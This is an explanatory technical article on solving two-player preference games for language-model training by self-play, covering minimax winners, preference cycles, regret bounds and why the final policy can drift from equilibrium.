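# Solving two-player preference games by self-play, with win rates as the reward

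## What is a preference game, and what counts as solving it?

A preference game is a two-player game in which both players respond to the same prompt and a judge picks the better response. Researchers use such games to train language models on human feedback, since people generally find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. One family of methods solves the game by self-play, in which a model competes against its own samples and its win rate is its reward. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method of this kind, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Two other methods, SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization, brought the idea to language models.

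A *policy* π, such as a language model, gives a probability to each response y for a prompt x. The *preference function* P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a judge prefers y to y'. The judge can be a crowd of people, a model trained on their votes, or a language model instructed to compare responses. One response must win, so P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, and any response wins half the time against itself. The notation below mostly omits the prompt because it matters little for the theory.

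The usual way to learn from comparisons has two steps. First, one fits a *reward*, a single score r(y) for each response, under the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In that model the probability that y beats y' depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y') − r(y))).

Then reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward, looks for a policy with a high average score. Most versions subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, the fixed model from which training starts. The penalty is a multiple of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

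KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The divergence of π from π_ref is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts weight on responses that are rare under π_ref. If π_ref assigns probability 1/3 to each of three responses, a policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, while one that splits 40/40/20 has a divergence of about 0.04.

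### A cycle that no score can express

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Scores that matched these majority preferences would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't help if the response with the higher score must still win the majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, a reward can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also shows that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

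A fitting program will still return scores. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, which are 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for A, 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 for B, and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 for C. The fitted scores are about +0.13 for B, 0 for C and −0.13 for A. They imply that B beats A 57% of the time, but the judge prefers B to A only 40% of the time. Maximizing this reward without a penalty gives a policy that always answers B, and an opponent that always answers A beats it 60% of the time.

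The ranking also depends on which comparisons are in the data, even when the judge's preferences stay the same. With twice as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, the three fitted scores tie. With three times as many, A comes first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a learned reward depends on the distribution its training responses were drawn from, while a model that takes both responses as input essentially does not.

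They also point out that a policy with a higher average reward can have a lower win rate, even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly and there is no cycle. Suppose one policy always gives a response with score 1, and another gives a response with score 0 nine times in ten and a response with score 20 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average reward but loses about two comparisons in three. This matters only when training cannot reach every policy, because always giving the response with score 20 would be best by both measures.

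### The game and its minimax winner

The alternative is to use win rates directly instead of the score. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a response drawn from policy π beats one drawn from policy π'. The first player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the second chooses π' and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). Subtracting 1/2 from both payoffs makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The game is also *symmetric*, since both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs.

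A *minimax winner* is a policy that wins at least half the time against every opponent. To find it in the example, let a, b and c be the policy's probabilities of giving each of the three responses. Its win rate against a mixed opponent is an average of its win rates against single responses, so we only need to ensure that no single response beats it more than half the time, which gives one condition per response.

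- A gains 0.1 on B and loses 0.2 on C, so 0.1b − 0.2c ≤ 0, which means b ≤ 2c.
- B loses 0.1 on A and gains 0.2 on C, so −0.1a + 0.2c ≤ 0, which means a ≥ 2c.
- C gains 0.2 on A and loses 0.2 on B, so 0.2a − 0.2b ≤ 0, which means a ≤ b.

Together these give 2c ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 2c, so a = b = 2c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the only solution is the mixture of 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. As a check, A wins half of its comparisons against this mixture (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5), and so do B and C.

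A gets as much probability as B, even though A had the lowest Bradley-Terry score and B had the highest. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the win margin between the other two. C gets the least because the margin between A and B is the smallest.

A minimax winner exists for any preference function over finitely many responses, as long as policies can randomize among them. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee against any opponent. By symmetry, the second player can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to 1 − v. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that in a game of this kind, the most one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can impose. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2.

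According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered such mixtures in voting theory in 1965, and Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984. They are called maximal lotteries in social choice theory and von Neumann winners in work on learning from pairwise duels. When both players use such a mixture, they are in Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. The mixture is almost always unique, and linear programming computes it efficiently when the table of win rates is small enough to write down. Swamy and colleagues, who call it a minimax winner, note that if two populations agree on one, it remains a minimax winner after the populations are merged, which matters to anyone who reuses preference data.

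The solution is sometimes a single response rather than a mixture. If one response beats every other response more than half the time (a *Condorcet winner*, in voting theory), the minimax winner always gives that response, because any policy that sometimes gives something else loses to it. Liu and colleagues proved the converse, again ignoring ties, that a policy that always gives one response can solve the game only if that response is a Condorcet winner. If we add to the example a response D that beats each of A, B and C 51% of the time, the solution is D alone, even though A, B and C still form a cycle.

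### Measuring the distance from a solution

Training rarely reaches the minimax winner exactly, so we measure how far off a policy is by its *exploitability*, the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against it exceeds 1/2. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) uses the same measure with terminology from social choice. An ε-maximal lottery has a win rate of at least 1/2 − ε against every opponent, so its exploitability is at most ε.

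| Policy in the example | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 70% | 0.20 |
| Always B | A | 60% | 0.10 |
| Always C | B | 70% | 0.20 |
| A third each | B | 53.3% | 0.033 |
| 40% A, 40% B, 20% C | none does better than half | 50% | 0 |

B, the response with the highest reward, is the least exploitable of the three single responses here, but even the simplest mixture is two thirds less exploitable than B.

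Many papers report the *duality gap*, which is the best opponent's win rate against a policy minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. For "always B" it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In this symmetric game, the gap is twice the exploitability. Swamy and colleagues rescale preferences to run from −1 to 1 by using 2P − 1, which doubles their distance from a tie.

The other measure is *regret*, which applies to a learner that plays many rounds and can change its policy between them. After T rounds, regret is the total reward the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned, minus the learner's total reward. Suppose a learner answers B for 100 rounds against an opponent that always answers A. It can expect 40 wins, while always answering C would have brought 70, so its regret is 30 and grows by 0.3 a round for as long as it keeps answering B. A *no-regret* method is one whose average regret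 per round tends to zero however the opponents behave. The guarantees for self-play methods use a bound on regret to bound exploitability.

### Where cycles come from, and how common they are

Raters can produce a cycle as a group even when each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose 30% of raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. These are the win rates in the running example. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

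Disagreement between groups produces a cycle only when their rankings differ in certain ways. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of labelers holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and got a cycle in about 6% of draws. They also proved that if three or more labelers each draw a random ranking from a standard model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. That theorem gives limited cause for concern, because it requires only one cycle among a great many responses, and the cycles come from taking majority votes in a small panel. In their ranking model, the chance that a random labeler prefers one response to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly.

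Individuals seem to have fairly consistent preferences. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity in human and animal data as relatively scarce. Groups are less consistent. In *TasteRoute* (2026), a study of preferences over generated videos, the annotators' majority verdicts form a cycle in 7% of the pools of videos. In the elections gathered by *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), one option beats every other in 86%, and in a further 8% some option ties with at least one other but loses to none. In the remaining 6% every option loses to some other, so there must be a cycle among the top options. That share is 35% for rankings of cities, so the rate depends on what people are comparing.

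Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed the largest recent set of human votes on language models, 1.8 million from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Statistical models that allow intransitive win rates predicted held-out votes almost no better than one Bradley-Terry score per language model. But the scores misjudged the odds between closely related language models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. These figures average over prompts, which can hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt, and a preference game compares answers to a single prompt.

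How often language-model judges are non-transitive depends heavily on whether one counts single instructions or averages over many. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI judges compare answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were of similar strength. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21% to 23%, largely because its verdicts depended on the order of the answers. When averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models contained no strict cycle.

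In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found that even among single texts, strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for each of six newer judges. They gave the judges pairs of school texts in both orders and counted a reversed verdict as a tie. Roughly 4% to 29% of triples were still non-transitive, but nearly all of these had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, yet A beats C", as one would expect from a judge that cannot separate close pairs. The texts also varied along one fairly clear dimension, readability or essay quality, which is the kind of difference a single score is most likely to capture.

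Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models harder comparisons, using sets of 50 jokes, people in self-driving-car dilemmas, cities (by population) or isotopes (by half-life). In nearly every case the choices were less consistent than a single ranking plus random noise could explain, even with the prompt wording and the order of presentation fixed. Their test is stricter than a search for cycles because it also counts cases where A beats B and B beats C, but A beats C by too small a margin. Some of the cases were true cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice an athlete before an executive and an executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

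A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted these choices better than a single ranking, as if the choices came from several voters who disagreed. The same method split human votes on the driving dilemmas into three components. The largest (59%) favored protecting children and pregnant women, the second (26%) favored protecting law-abiding people of high status, and the third made up the remaining 15%. On factual questions, the mixture looked more like confusion. For example, Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main inferred ranking placed it forty-first, and some of its other rankings placed it third.

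Strict cycles therefore occur in most of these data, but only in a minority of cases. They may be more common in self-play than in these data on average, because self-play compares samples from one policy. Such samples tend to be close in quality, and Xu and colleagues saw the most non-transitivity among close pairs.

### Limits of the solution

A minimax winner is only as good as the judge that defines the game. If the judge favours long answers, the solution is a policy that gives long answers, and getting closer to the equilibrium will not correct this. The preference function also measures only how often a response wins, not by how much. A response that 51% of raters slightly prefer to each alternative is a Condorcet winner even if the other 49% find it offensive.

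This weakens supporters' frequent claim that the game's solution reflects diverse opinions. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of rater in nearly equal numbers. The reward-maximizing policy picks one response and switches abruptly to another when the proportions shift slightly, while the equilibrium gives each response a probability near one third and changes smoothly. That is an advantage when preferences cycle. But with only two responses and a 51/49 split, the minimax winner puts all its probability on the majority's choice. Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. In the running example, 30% of raters like A best and 30% like C best, but A gets twice the probability of C.

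The guarantee also holds only on average over random draws. A user receives one response, and whether it is A, B or C, there is another that at least 60% of raters would have preferred.

Finally, "every opponent" means every policy allowed in the game. If no allowed policy ever answers C, then A is the minimax winner because it beats B 60% of the time, even though a policy that always answers C would beat it 70% of the time. The allowed policies must also include mixtures. Swamy and colleagues assume that the set of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. If the only policies were "always A", "always B" and "always C", each would lose to one of the others and the game would have no minimax winner.

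## Why can one policy playing itself replace two opponents?

The usual way to solve a zero-sum game by learning is to train two players against each other. After each round, each player updates its policy to win more often against the policy the other just used. If both use no-regret methods, their average policies over the rounds approach a solution. Swamy and colleagues showed that a preference game doesn't need the second player, because the game is symmetric and the second player would only repeat what the first does.

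### Two learners trained against each other

The older method comes from work on repeated games. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) studied a learner that keeps a weight on every option and picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller for options that did worse. Over T rounds with N options, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 ln N / T) + ln N / T, however the opponent plays. If the opponent always picks the most damaging reply, the learner's average strategy nearly solves the game.

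Two such learners can also serve as each other's opponents. Let p_t and q_t be their policies in round t, and p̄ and q̄ the averages of these policies over T rounds. By the definition of regret,

first player's average win rate ≥ max_π P(π ≻ q̄) − Reg₁/T,

second player's average win rate ≥ max_π P(π ≻ p̄) − Reg₂/T.

The two win rates on the left add up to 1. Adding the two lines and subtracting 1/2 from each maximum therefore shows that the exploitabilities of p̄ and q̄ sum to at most (Reg₁ + Reg₂)/T. Both averages approach minimax winners as the average regrets shrink.

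The method reached preference learning through *dueling bandits*, a problem that Yue and colleagues formulated in 2009. In each round, a program picks two options and learns only which one wins. For instance, a search engine can interleave the results of two rankings and record which ranking's links users click. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) proposed Sparring, in which two ordinary bandit algorithms each pick one option. The algorithm whose option wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 of their test settings, each with six options. But Ailon and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it when the options' values are fixed, because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing.

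Another method, Doubler, does have a proven bound. Only one player learns at a time, while its opponent replays choices that the learner made in the previous stage. Each stage is twice as long as the one before. This is a kind of self-play against a frozen copy of the learner. However, the proof assumes that every option has a hidden utility, which rules out cyclic preferences.

In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped that assumption and introduced the name "von Neumann winner". They ran two copies of Exp4.P against each other. Exp4.P is a bandit algorithm whose guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the rewards. With K options and a finite set Π of policies, the regret over T duels is of order √(K T ln |Π|), and one player's average policy approaches a von Neumann winner at a rate of √(K ln |Π| / T). The running time and memory grow in proportion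 to the number of policies, which makes the method impractical for large sets. They therefore designed two other methods that search the policies by calling an ordinary classification program, so that the number of duels needed grows only with the logarithm of |Π|.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extended the approach to tasks with many steps. In their game, each player acts in its own copy of the task without seeing the other's, and at the end a judge compares the two *trajectories*, the full records of states and actions. They proved that an equilibrium of this game gives a minimax winner of the original problem.

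How hard the game is to solve depends on what the judge compares. If the judge compares only final states, such as the condition of the kitchen after a cleaning robot has finished, each player can use an algorithm for *adversarial* decision problems, in which the task stays the same but an adversary may change the rewards between episodes. At the end of each episode, one player gets the judge's verdict as its reward and the other gets the opposite verdict. With S states, A actions and H steps, reducing the duality gap to ε takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes. For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapted a more elaborate algorithm for games with hidden information. They left open whether one can find a minimax winner by solving a standard single-player reinforcement learning problem.

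### One copy is enough

SPO runs a single no-regret method. In each round, the reward of a response is its win rate against the method's own current policy π_t:

r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) = Σ_y' π_t(y') P(y ≻ y').

Swamy and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the equal mixture of all the policies used is an approximate minimax winner, with a duality gap of at most 2 Reg(T)/T. In the proof, they consider two copies of the method, with policies p_t and q_t, and show by induction that the copies never differ.

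1. Both copies start from the same policy.
2. Suppose that p_t = q_t in some round. The first player's reward for a response y is P(y ≻ q_t). The second player wants to make the first player's win rate P(p_t ≻ y) as small as possible. That is the same as maximizing 1 − P(p_t ≻ y), which equals P(y ≻ p_t). Since p_t = q_t, every response has the same reward for both players.
3. The copies now have the same history and the same new rewards, so they make the same update, and p_{t+1} = q_{t+1}.

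We can therefore run one copy to learn what both would have done, and the result for two players applies. If the method uses random numbers, the copies can share them.

There is a shorter proof that never mentions a second player. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the learner's total reward over T rounds is T/2 whatever it does. A fixed policy π would have earned the sum of P(π ≻ π_t) over the rounds. The regret is therefore

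Reg(T) = max_π Σ_t [ P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ].

Let π̄ be the mixture that picks one of the T policies at random and responds with it. The average of P(π ≻ π_t) over the rounds is then just P(π ≻ π̄). Dividing by T gives

Reg(T)/T = max_π P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2,

and the right-hand side is the exploitability of π̄. Average regret and exploitability are the same number here, so an upper bound on one is an upper bound on the other. This agrees with the theorem, since the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

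The average reward therefore can't measure progress. In ordinary reinforcement learning it should rise during training, but in self-play it stays at 1/2 throughout.

### What the theorem assumes

The method has to be no-regret for any sequence of rewards, including one that changes in response to the method's own behavior. Many natural training schemes don't meet this requirement. Suppose we train the policy in each round all the way to the best reply to its predecessor. In the running example, where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%, a policy that starts at "always B" would switch to A, then to C, then back to B, and repeat this cycle forever. The mixture of these policies plays each response a third of the time. Its exploitability is 0.033, and further rounds won't improve it. A no-regret method avoids this by moving only part of the way in each round.

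The guarantee applies to the mixture π̄, not to the final policy, which may still be circling the solution. Using the mixture means storing all T policies, or at least a sample of them, and picking one at random for each response. Swamy and colleagues assume that the policy class is convex, so that a single policy in the class can produce the same distribution of responses. That policy must mix whole responses. If one stored policy always writes "yes, yes" and another always writes "no, no", averaging their probabilities word by word would sometimes produce "yes, no", which neither of them ever writes.

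The basic theorem assumes *full feedback*, meaning that the learner receives the exact reward of every possible response in every round, including responses it has never produced.

### A reward that moves with the policy

During any one update, r_t is an ordinary reward function, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can take a step towards higher reward. That step changes the policy, which in turn changes the reward function. The running example shows how much the rewards change.

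| Current policy | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.360 |
| 40% A, 40% B, 20% C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

B has the highest reward at the start, so the policy shifts towards B. Once B is common, A becomes the best response because it beats B, and C's reward falls to 0.360 because C usually loses to B. At the minimax winner, all three rewards are equal, so shifting towards any of the three gains nothing.

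This settles only part of the question that Wang and colleagues left open. SPO needs just one player and works with preferences over whole trajectories, but it doesn't solve a standard problem with one fixed reward, so it still needs a method that can handle changing rewards. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of method for their two players.

A fixed reward alone could not single out the minimax winner when the only winner is a mixture, because always giving the response with the highest reward would be optimal. For example, if we froze the rewards in the last row of the table, "always B" would earn as much reward as the 40/40/20 mixture. A KL penalty can make the optimal policy a mixture, but we would already have to know the right mixture to choose a reward that yields it.

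### How many rounds the guarantee needs

The most common no-regret method in this literature is the *exponential-weights update*,

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η r_t(y)),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Researchers also call it Hedge, multiplicative weights, mirror descent with KL divergence, or soft policy iteration. With η = 0.04, a response that wins every comparison gains about 4% per round relative to one that loses every comparison.

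Applying the update t times multiplies the starting probability of y by exp(η t P(y ≻ π̄_t)), up to normalization, where π̄_t is the mixture of the t policies so far. The resulting policy therefore favors responses that do well on average against its past versions, even though each step uses only the current opponent. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes the update as a soft version of fictitious play, an older method in which a player gives the single best reply to the opponent's average past behavior.

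The regret bound takes only a few lines, and it shows where the number of responses enters. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights*, also based their analysis on KL divergence. Take any opponent π and ask how much closer to π the update brings the policy. From the update formula,

KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = η P(π ≻ π_t) − ln Z_t,

where Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η r_t(y)) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 under π_t, so a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives ln Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Therefore

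η [ P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) + η²/8.

An opponent that beats the current policy by a clear margin thus pulls the policy towards itself. It can't do this forever, because the divergence starts at some finite value and can't fall below zero. When we add up the inequality over T rounds, the divergences cancel except for those at the two ends, and we get

P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + η/8.

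If training starts from the uniform policy over N responses, the divergence is at most ln N for every opponent. The best choice of η is then √(8 ln N / T), and the exploitability of the mixture is at most √(ln N / (2T)). This is about half of Freund and Schapire's 1996 bound. To bring exploitability down to ε, we need T = ln N / (2ε²) rounds, with η = 4ε.

For three responses and ε = 0.01, the number of rounds is 1.10 / 0.0002, or about 5,500. Halving ε quadruples this number.

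The bound is for the worst case over all preference functions with N responses. In the running example, every win rate lies between 30% and 70%, so the rewards span 0.4 instead of 1. This multiplies the η²/8 term by 0.4² = 0.16. With a larger learning rate of 0.25, the same proof then gives about 880 rounds.

Now suppose the responses are all texts of 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are N = 50,000^500 such texts, a number with about 2,350 digits. But the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, and ln N = 500 × 10.82, or about 5,410. The bound is therefore about 27 million rounds. That is few for so many responses, but far more than we could run when training a large model. The bound also assumes that we know the exact win rate of every text in each round.

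### Starting from a good model

Preference training usually starts from a language model π_1 that already writes sensible answers, rather than from a uniform policy, which would produce random strings of tokens. The bound used ln N only as the largest possible value of KL(π ‖ π_1) for a uniform π_1, so for other starting models we can leave the divergence in the bound. If we choose η to suit D, the mixture loses by at most √(D / 2T) to any opponent whose divergence from π_1 is at most D.

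This can save a lot. If an opponent never makes any response more than 100 times as likely as the starting model does, its divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many texts there are. An opponent that always gives the same response y has a divergence of −ln π_1(y), which is 13.8 if the starting model gives y one time in a million.

| Start | Opponents covered | Largest divergence | Rounds for a margin of 0.01 |
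|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 responses | All | 1.10 | 5,500 |
| Uniform, all 500-token texts | All | 5,410 | 27 million |
| Good model | Those that raise no probability more than 100-fold | 4.6 | 23,000 |
| Good model | One response with starting probability of one in a million | 13.8 | 69,000 |

This saving comes with a weaker guarantee against opponents that behave very differently from the starting model. If the model would almost never write a particular excellent answer, a policy that always gives that answer may keep beating the mixture for a very long time. A response with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because the update only multiplies probabilities. The count of 23,000 rounds therefore means that it takes few rounds to find improvements the starting model has a realistic chance of writing, not that the whole game is easy to solve from a good start.

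With many prompts, the argument applies to each prompt separately if every round updates the policy exactly on all of them. Updates to a neural network are only approximate, and errors on one prompt can spread to others, so the guarantee needs further assumptions when the policy is a neural network.

### When only sampled preferences are available

In practice, the learner gets only a few verdicts on pairs of responses, not the full table of rewards. Swamy and colleagues extend the theorem to this case when the number of options is finite. In each round, they draw two options from the current policy and ask the judge to compare them. To estimate the rewards, they divide the verdict by the probability of the option they drew and assign zero to the options they did not draw.

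The estimate equals the true reward on average. Suppose C has probability 0.2 and a reward of 0.5. If the draw is not C, the estimate for C is 0. If the draw is C, the estimate is 1/0.2 = 5 when C wins and 0 when it loses. The average is 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, which matches C's reward. The two imaginary players receive the same estimates, so they still make identical updates, and the induction holds.

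Single estimates are very noisy, though, especially for rare options. An option with a probability of one in a thousand gets an estimate of 1,000 when it is drawn and wins. The method therefore also makes a small share of its draws uniformly at random. The exploitability of the mixture still falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, but the constant is much larger. In the bound that Dudík and colleagues proved for sparring, the number of options K appears under the square root, where the full-feedback bound has only its logarithm. This hardly matters for three responses, but with one option for each 500-token text, the learner would need more comparisons than there are texts before the bound guaranteed anything.

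The dependence on the number of options is weaker if few of them matter. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes Sparse Sparring, a method that gradually excludes options that cannot be part of the von Neumann winner. If the winner is unique and uses only s options, the regret grows as √(sT), plus a constant that depends on the preferences. That would help if a prompt had few good answers and the learner could rule out the others with few comparisons, but it would still have to try those others first.

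Estimating every reward is infeasible for large problems. The practical version of SPO instead draws k ≥ 2 responses to the same prompt from the current policy and scores each by its average result against the other k − 1. These scores are unbiased estimates of the win-rate reward for the sampled responses. The method relies on a neural network to generalize beyond the sample, and the theorem does not cover this generalization.

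With human judges, training cannot stop for a new verdict after every sample, so Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy while a batch of pairs accumulates and then sending the whole batch for labeling. According to their analysis, the method remains no-regret if the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

### Responses built in many steps

So far a response has been a single choice, but a robot's trajectory or a text written token by token is a sequence of H choices from a set of actions 𝒜. Swamy and colleagues give a version of SPO for this case that runs a separate exponential-weights update at each possible history, which for a text means each possible beginning. The reward for an action after a given history is the expected final win rate if the policy takes that action and then continues as usual.

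The proof bounds the total regret with the performance difference lemma, a known identity that writes the difference in reward between two policies as a sum of H differences, one per step, along the path that the competing policy would take. Each term is small because each history has its own no-regret method. The mixture is then an approximate minimax winner with a gap of 8H√(log|𝒜| / T). The payoffs run from −1 to 1, so in win probability the exploitability is at most a quarter of this, or 2H√(log|𝒜| / T).

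This bound is much weaker than the one for whole responses because the text length H now multiplies the square root, whereas in the earlier bound it was inside the square root, as part of ln N. With H = 500 and 50,000 possible tokens, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 108 billion rounds, 4,000 times as many as before. For language models, however, Swamy and colleagues treat the whole response as one choice, so the simple update and its better bound apply again.

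The multi-step version matters more in tasks such as robot control, where the environment responds to each action and the learner can't simply assign a probability to each trajectory. For these tasks, they suggest dividing a trajectory's win rate equally among its H steps. The rewards still add up to the same total, so the same policies remain optimal, and standard algorithms get the reward they expect at every step.

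### A faster rate when one policy clearly wins

Swamy and colleagues prove that the method, though designed for cycles, converges faster in some cases without them. Suppose one of N policies beats every other by a margin of at least Δ, and no two of the others differ by more than Δ. With exponential weights, the mixture's distance from the minimax winner after T rounds falls roughly as N/(ΔT), up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√T. Ten times the accuracy takes a little over ten times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many under the general bound.

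The proof tracks the probability that the learner plays the winner. Under these assumptions, the winner's reward is always at least as high as any other policy's, and its lead grows as the opponent plays the winner more often. The winner's probability starts at 1/N and never falls below that, so its lead has a minimum size and the other policies' probabilities shrink exponentially. After an initial phase, the learner almost always plays the winner and adds almost nothing to its regret. The learning rate can stay at 1 throughout, whereas the general bound requires a smaller learning rate for longer runs.

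The condition on the other policies is more restrictive than it sounds. The theorem doesn't apply if we again add the response D, which beats each of A, B and C 51% of the time, because D's margins are far smaller than those within the cycle. Ordinary Bradley-Terry preferences can violate the condition too. If three responses have scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, the best beats the second 52% of the time, while the second beats the third 87% of the time.

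For Bradley-Terry preferences, a simpler argument still gives the fast rate. The response with the highest score has a better win rate than any other response against every opponent. Its reward is therefore the highest in every round by at least a fixed amount, and the shares of the other responses shrink exponentially. The total regret stays below a constant, so the exploitability of the mixture falls as 1/T. The constant grows as the top two scores get closer, and if they nearly tie, the general bound can be better for many rounds.

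## Does the policy being trained converge, or only the average of its past versions?

The self-play guarantee applies to the mixture of all the policies from a training run, but developers normally deploy only the last one. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the final policy converges too. If preferences form a cycle, the final policy can move away from the minimax winner even as the average approaches it.

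### Every step leads away from the equilibrium

In the running example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the minimax winner, or equilibrium, π* is 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. Suppose training starts from the uniform policy and takes one exact exponential-weights step with η = 2. The rewards for A, B and C are 0.467, 0.533 and 0.500, so the new policy is about (0.311, 0.356, 0.333). B's share has risen towards its equilibrium value of 40%, but A's has fallen further below the same value. The divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) rises from 0.0437 to 0.0452.

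A different learning rate would not have helped. The identity behind the regret bound, applied to π*, gives the change in divergence:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = ln Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t), where Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η r_t(y)).

If π* has *full support*, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability, this change can't be negative.

1. No response beats π* more than half the time. The responses' win rates against π*, weighted by their probabilities under π*, average exactly 1/2, because π* ties with itself. With every weight positive, each win rate must be exactly 1/2. Every policy therefore ties with π*, and P(π* ≻ π_t) = 1/2.
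2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average reward under π_t is 1/2, so Z_t ≥ exp(η/2) and ln Z_t ≥ η/2.

The change is therefore at least η/2 − η/2 = 0. It is zero only if all rewards are equal, which means π_t is already an equilibrium.

The policy circles the equilibrium and drifts outwards. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium, one circuit takes about 35 rounds and triples the divergence when η = 2, but takes about 700 rounds and increases it by only about 6% when η = 0.1. Smaller steps slow the drift but never reverse it. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* credits Bailey and Piliouras (2018) with the proof that exponential weights diverges in this way in zero-sum games.

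This doesn't contradict the guarantee for the average, since policies on opposite sides of the circuit cancel out in the average. In this example, after 10,000 rounds with η = 0.1, the average's exploitability is at most 0.0031 by the regret bound, but the final policy is farther from the equilibrium in KL divergence than the uniform policy it started from.

Most texts a language model could produce are nonsense, so a realistic equilibrium would not have full support. As long as π_t still gives some responses that lose to π*, P(π* ≻ π_t) exceeds 1/2 and a small enough step reduces the divergence. Once those responses are rare, however, the full-support argument applies to the remaining ones, and the policy starts to circle if they form a cycle.

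### Why not keep the average?

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The bound for a good starting model required 23,000 rounds, and storing one copy per round would take about 370 terabytes. A random sample of 100 copies would still take 1.6 terabytes, and a server would have to keep all 100 ready.

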